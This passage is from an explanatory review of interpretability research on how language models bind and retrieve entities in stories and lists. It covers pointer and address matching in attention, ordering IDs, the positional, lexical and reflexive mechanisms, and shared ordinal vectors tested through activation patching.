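The pointer and the address don't have to be identical vectors. To compare two tokens, attention multiplies the later token's activation by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query vector, and the earlier token's by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key vector. Their dot product gives the score. For a pointer $p$ and an address $a$, this is, apart from a scaling factor,

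$$(W_Q\,p)^{T}(W_K\,a) = p^{T}\,(W_Q^{T}W_K)\,a.$$

This has the same form as the matching score in Feng and colleagues' propositional probes.

The main test uses a second story in which Carla and the cup come first and the drinks are new, so the answer to the same question is "tea". Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's activation from this story into Llama-3-70B-Instruct's run on the original story, one layer at a time. Copying it after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", so by then the activation contains the answer itself. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer". That is the wrong answer for both stories, but beer is the first drink in the original story, so a pointer to the first drink would retrieve it. Neither a damaged activation nor a copied answer would explain this effect, which was consistent across 80 pairs of stories.

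Other tests located the copies. Replacing the activations at the two drinks with those from a story told in the opposite order flipped the answer, most reliably at layers 33 to 38. Changing the ordering IDs at the characters and containers in layers 20 to 34 flipped it only when the researchers held the drinks' activations fixed. Otherwise the address changed along with the pointer, and the two still matched. This would also explain why Feng and Steinhardt's double swap restored the right answer.

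If the story adds that Bob can watch Carla, the model seems to use another lookback to work out what Bob knows. According to *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), it is only partly clear what this lookback retrieves. Prakash and colleagues suspect that it retrieves Carla's ordering ID.

They report the same mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. But most smaller models can't do the task, including models closely related to those in the 2024 paper. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 35% of the simpler questions correctly, and Llama-2-7B only 1%. The stories have just two of everything, so the IDs could be two labels rather than places on a longer scale.

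If Llama2-7B uses lookbacks for its boxes, shifting Box Z along the OI direction changed the pointer but not the addresses in the context. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) supports this kind of matching between pointer and address in Gemma-9B. Changing the binding ID in attention's query vectors switched the answer in 47% of cases, but changing it in both the query and key vectors did so in only 12%, close to the rate for a random direction. Among the key vectors, those at the objects had the largest effect on the answer, while changing only those at the boxes moved attention without changing the logits. This fits with the model storing the address next to the attribute.

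Li and Webb found a similar division of labour in the small transformer in which their edit at the query flipped every answer. They copied the outputs of individual attention heads between prompts and found that two heads in the first layer carried information about which pair the query referred to. More heads carried the attribute itself, and most of these were a few layers higher, so this network also identifies the pair before it retrieves the attribute.

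*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* examined attention heads that attend to the correct box in lists of nine objects and nine boxes. In these heads, it found a subspace of two or three dimensions for order and another of nine or ten for the identity of the queried object. Swapping two boxes' coordinates in either subspace moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping them in both moved most of it.

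### When names matter too

Those heads evidently use more than order. Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured how much more, using lists of up to 20 groups of words that belong together, such as a person and a food. They distinguish three mechanisms.

The positional mechanism retrieves the answer by order. If the question is about the fourth group, the model takes the answer from the fourth group. The lexical mechanism uses a word from the question, so for a question about what Tim loves, the model looks for the group that contains Tim.

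The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer word itself. The need for it is clearest when a question asks for the word that came first. In "Tim loves tea", the model processes "Tim" before "tea", so the activation at "Tim" can't record what he loves. The model therefore can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a "Tim" marked with tea. Instead, it can store a pointer to "Tim" at the word "tea", retrieve the pointer when the question mentions tea, and follow it to "Tim".

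In ordinary text, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them with pairs of texts like this:

| Place in list | Original text | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

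They copied the last token's activation from the run on the other text into the run on the original, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. If that activation carries "second place", the model should answer "jam". If it carries "Ann", the model should answer "ale", which is what Ann loves in the original. If it carries a pointer to "pie", the model should answer "pie". If the copying has no effect, the model should still answer "tea".

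"Pie" is also the other text's answer, so the activation might contain the word itself rather than a pointer to it. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the other text's answer to "cod", which the original text never mentions. The model did not answer "cod". This is expected if the activation held a pointer, because the pointer would have nothing to point to. When they copied the activation one layer later, the model did answer "cod", so it can answer with a word that is missing from the text.

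In Gemma 2 2B with 20 groups, order almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group. In the middle of the list, order accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and the model relied more on the reflexive mechanism if the answer came first in its group and on the lexical mechanism if it came last. Some answers matched none of the three mechanisms' predictions but clustered around the place that order indicated. The 20% counts only exact matches, so it understates the influence of order.

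All nine models, which ranged from 2 to 72 billion parameters, showed the same broad pattern on two tasks. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran all ten tasks on two of the models and again found consistent results.

### Predicting the mixture

They also wrote a formula for the score $Y_i$ of the candidate answer in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}.$$

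Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The first term is a bell curve around $i_P$, so it also adds to the scores of neighbouring groups, and its width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list. Each of the other two terms adds to the score of a single group. The weights $w$ set the strength of each mechanism, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted them to Gemma 2 2B's outputs on a task about musicians.

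They then compared the predicted probabilities with the model's actual ones on held-out combinations of the three places. A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical, and 0 means they don't overlap. The table averages their results over the three places the answer can have within a group.

| Prediction | Similarity to the model's output |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| Order alone, as a bell curve | 0.76 |
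| Lexical and reflexive mechanisms only | 0.67 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.50 |
| Order alone, as one exact place | 0.44 |

A model that uses order alone and always picks exactly the right place scores 0.44, which is worse than a uniform guess, because it gives no weight to neighbouring groups. A blurred version of the same signal scores 0.76, so much of the failure comes from treating order as exact. These scores come from runs in which the researchers had made the mechanisms disagree. When they made order agree with the lexical or the reflexive mechanism, the language model consistently gave the answer that both indicated.

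The blur also appears in Gemma models when a text takes an object out of a box. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found that the removal lowered logits for objects in other boxes too, and that the effect depended on the boxes' places in the list. With two worked examples in the prompt, this dependence mostly disappeared, so the prompt may change which mechanism the model uses.

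Long stretches of filler made the order signal less precise. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues spread 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, Gemma 2 2B had almost no usable order information for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. The lexical mechanism also weakened. The researchers suggest this may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

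### What this means for the 2024 result

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two models on lists of every length from 3 to 20 groups and found that order became less reliable in the middle of the list as the lists grew. The 2024 lists had only seven pairs, which was short enough to make order look more reliable than it is in long lists.

The choice to edit only the first entity probably matters less. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests, the place the copied activation pointed to had a much larger effect than the place the original question was about, which had little. The 2024 edits pointed to every later place in the list.

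A bigger gap is that those edits changed the order code but kept the box's letter. A lexical mechanism could still have matched Box Z to the coffee, which may be why Dai and colleagues increased the measured distance by a quarter in their second edit. Their result still shows that order can override whatever else the model uses, but not that the model relies on order alone in an unedited run. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that the positional account predicted behaviour poorly in the earlier studies with seven pairs.

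### One address for each fact

In October 2026, Yufa Zhou tested whether the order code works across unrelated texts. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* proposes that the activation at the last token of the prompt is roughly

$$h = c + a_p,$$

where $c$ depends on the context and $a_p$ is an address shared by every context for the fact in place $p$. Changing the question from fact $p$ to fact $p'$ should then always add the same vector, $a_{p'} - a_p$. Zhou estimated this ordinal vector by averaging the change over many lists, then added it once to a question about a new list with new names and foods.

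The new lists had four facts each, so a vector that merely steered the model away from the original answer could have led it to any of the other three. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each edit produced the intended answer.

| Edit | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal vector | 84.1 | 53.9 | 36.2 |
| Random direction of the same length | at most 0.01 | at most 0.01 | at most 0.01 |
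| Activation from the intended question | 96.9 | 96.4 | 91.9 |
| Ordinal vector, facts in short paragraphs | 44.5 | 42.4 | 14.0 |

The third row shows the result of replacing the activation with the one the model produces for the intended question on the same list. This result is a fair upper limit for this kind of edit, and in Llama the edit falls far short of it. A shared order code clearly exists in all three models, but in Llama it often isn't enough to change the answer.

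Zhou's tests fill two gaps in the 2024 evidence by including the random control and covering all twelve moves between four places, including backward ones. In Qwen, moves to the first fact, which are all backward, succeeded 82% to 95% of the time in lists of four to eight facts. The vectors also worked without being stretched beyond their measured length.

### Counting facts

Zhou then tested whether the model counts facts or names. If Alice and Bob eat the apple, and then Carol eats the pear, Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. Across many such questions, the activation was closer to the address for the fact's place than to the one for the name's place 99.2% of the time in Qwen and 96.2% in both Gemma and Llama.

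The edits also indicate that the models' ordering follows facts rather than names. An ordinal vector chosen by counting facts produced the intended answer in 65.3% of cases in Qwen, 34.0% in Gemma and 12.1% in Llama, while one chosen by counting names never produced the answer expected from that count. This settles, at least for these models, a question that the 2024 texts left open.

The identity of the person in the question adds little to this code. In four-fact lists, at the layers Zhou edited, the person's identity explained at most 10% of the variation between questions beyond what the fact's place explained. This is compatible with Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that the other mechanisms matter most in the middle of longer lists.

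The shared code also lasts for only part of the computation. On one set of prompts in Gemma, the ordinal vector worked in 44.3% of cases at layer 22 and in none at layer 23. Later activations carry the answer's content instead. In one test, Zhou inserted a late activation from a run whose answer was "baked trout" into a run whose answer was "apple crumble", and the model answered "baked apple crumble". Prakash and colleagues saw a similar change from a pointer to a retrieved word.

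The code appears early in training. Zhou tested public training checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B by swapping the order of two facts and checking whether the vector between the questions about them reversed. After 5 billion tokens of training, the vector barely changed, as if the model represented each question by the person's name. By 42 billion tokens, it mostly reversed, although the model still answered only half of the four-fact questions correctly.

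### Why the middle is weak

In longer lists, the addresses get closer together. With eight facts, the distance between the last two addresses was 0.44 times the distance between the first two in Qwen, 0.25 times in Llama and 0.13 times in Gemma. If the model reads the fact whose address is nearest to its current activation, a small error is more likely to make it read the wrong fact when the addresses are close.

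The edits followed this pattern. Within each model, the distance from an address to its nearest neighbour explained 82% of the variation in how often the ordinal vector reached that address. In Qwen, the overall success rate of the edits fell from 75.6% with four facts to 33.7% with eight.

Zhou also removed facts from the end of a list and found that the addresses of the remaining facts hardly moved. The model therefore sets each address as the fact arrives, with less and less room for each new one, rather than spacing the addresses to fit the length of the list.

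This gives a geometric reason for the advantage of the first fact and the decline after it, but it explains the end of the list less well. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that order was sharp again at the last of 20 groups, although steady crowding should make late places hard to tell apart. The last address has a neighbour on only one side, which should help a little. Zhou found a slight recovery at the end of most lists, but it was much smaller than the one Gur-Arieh and colleagues observed, and the lists had at most eight facts.
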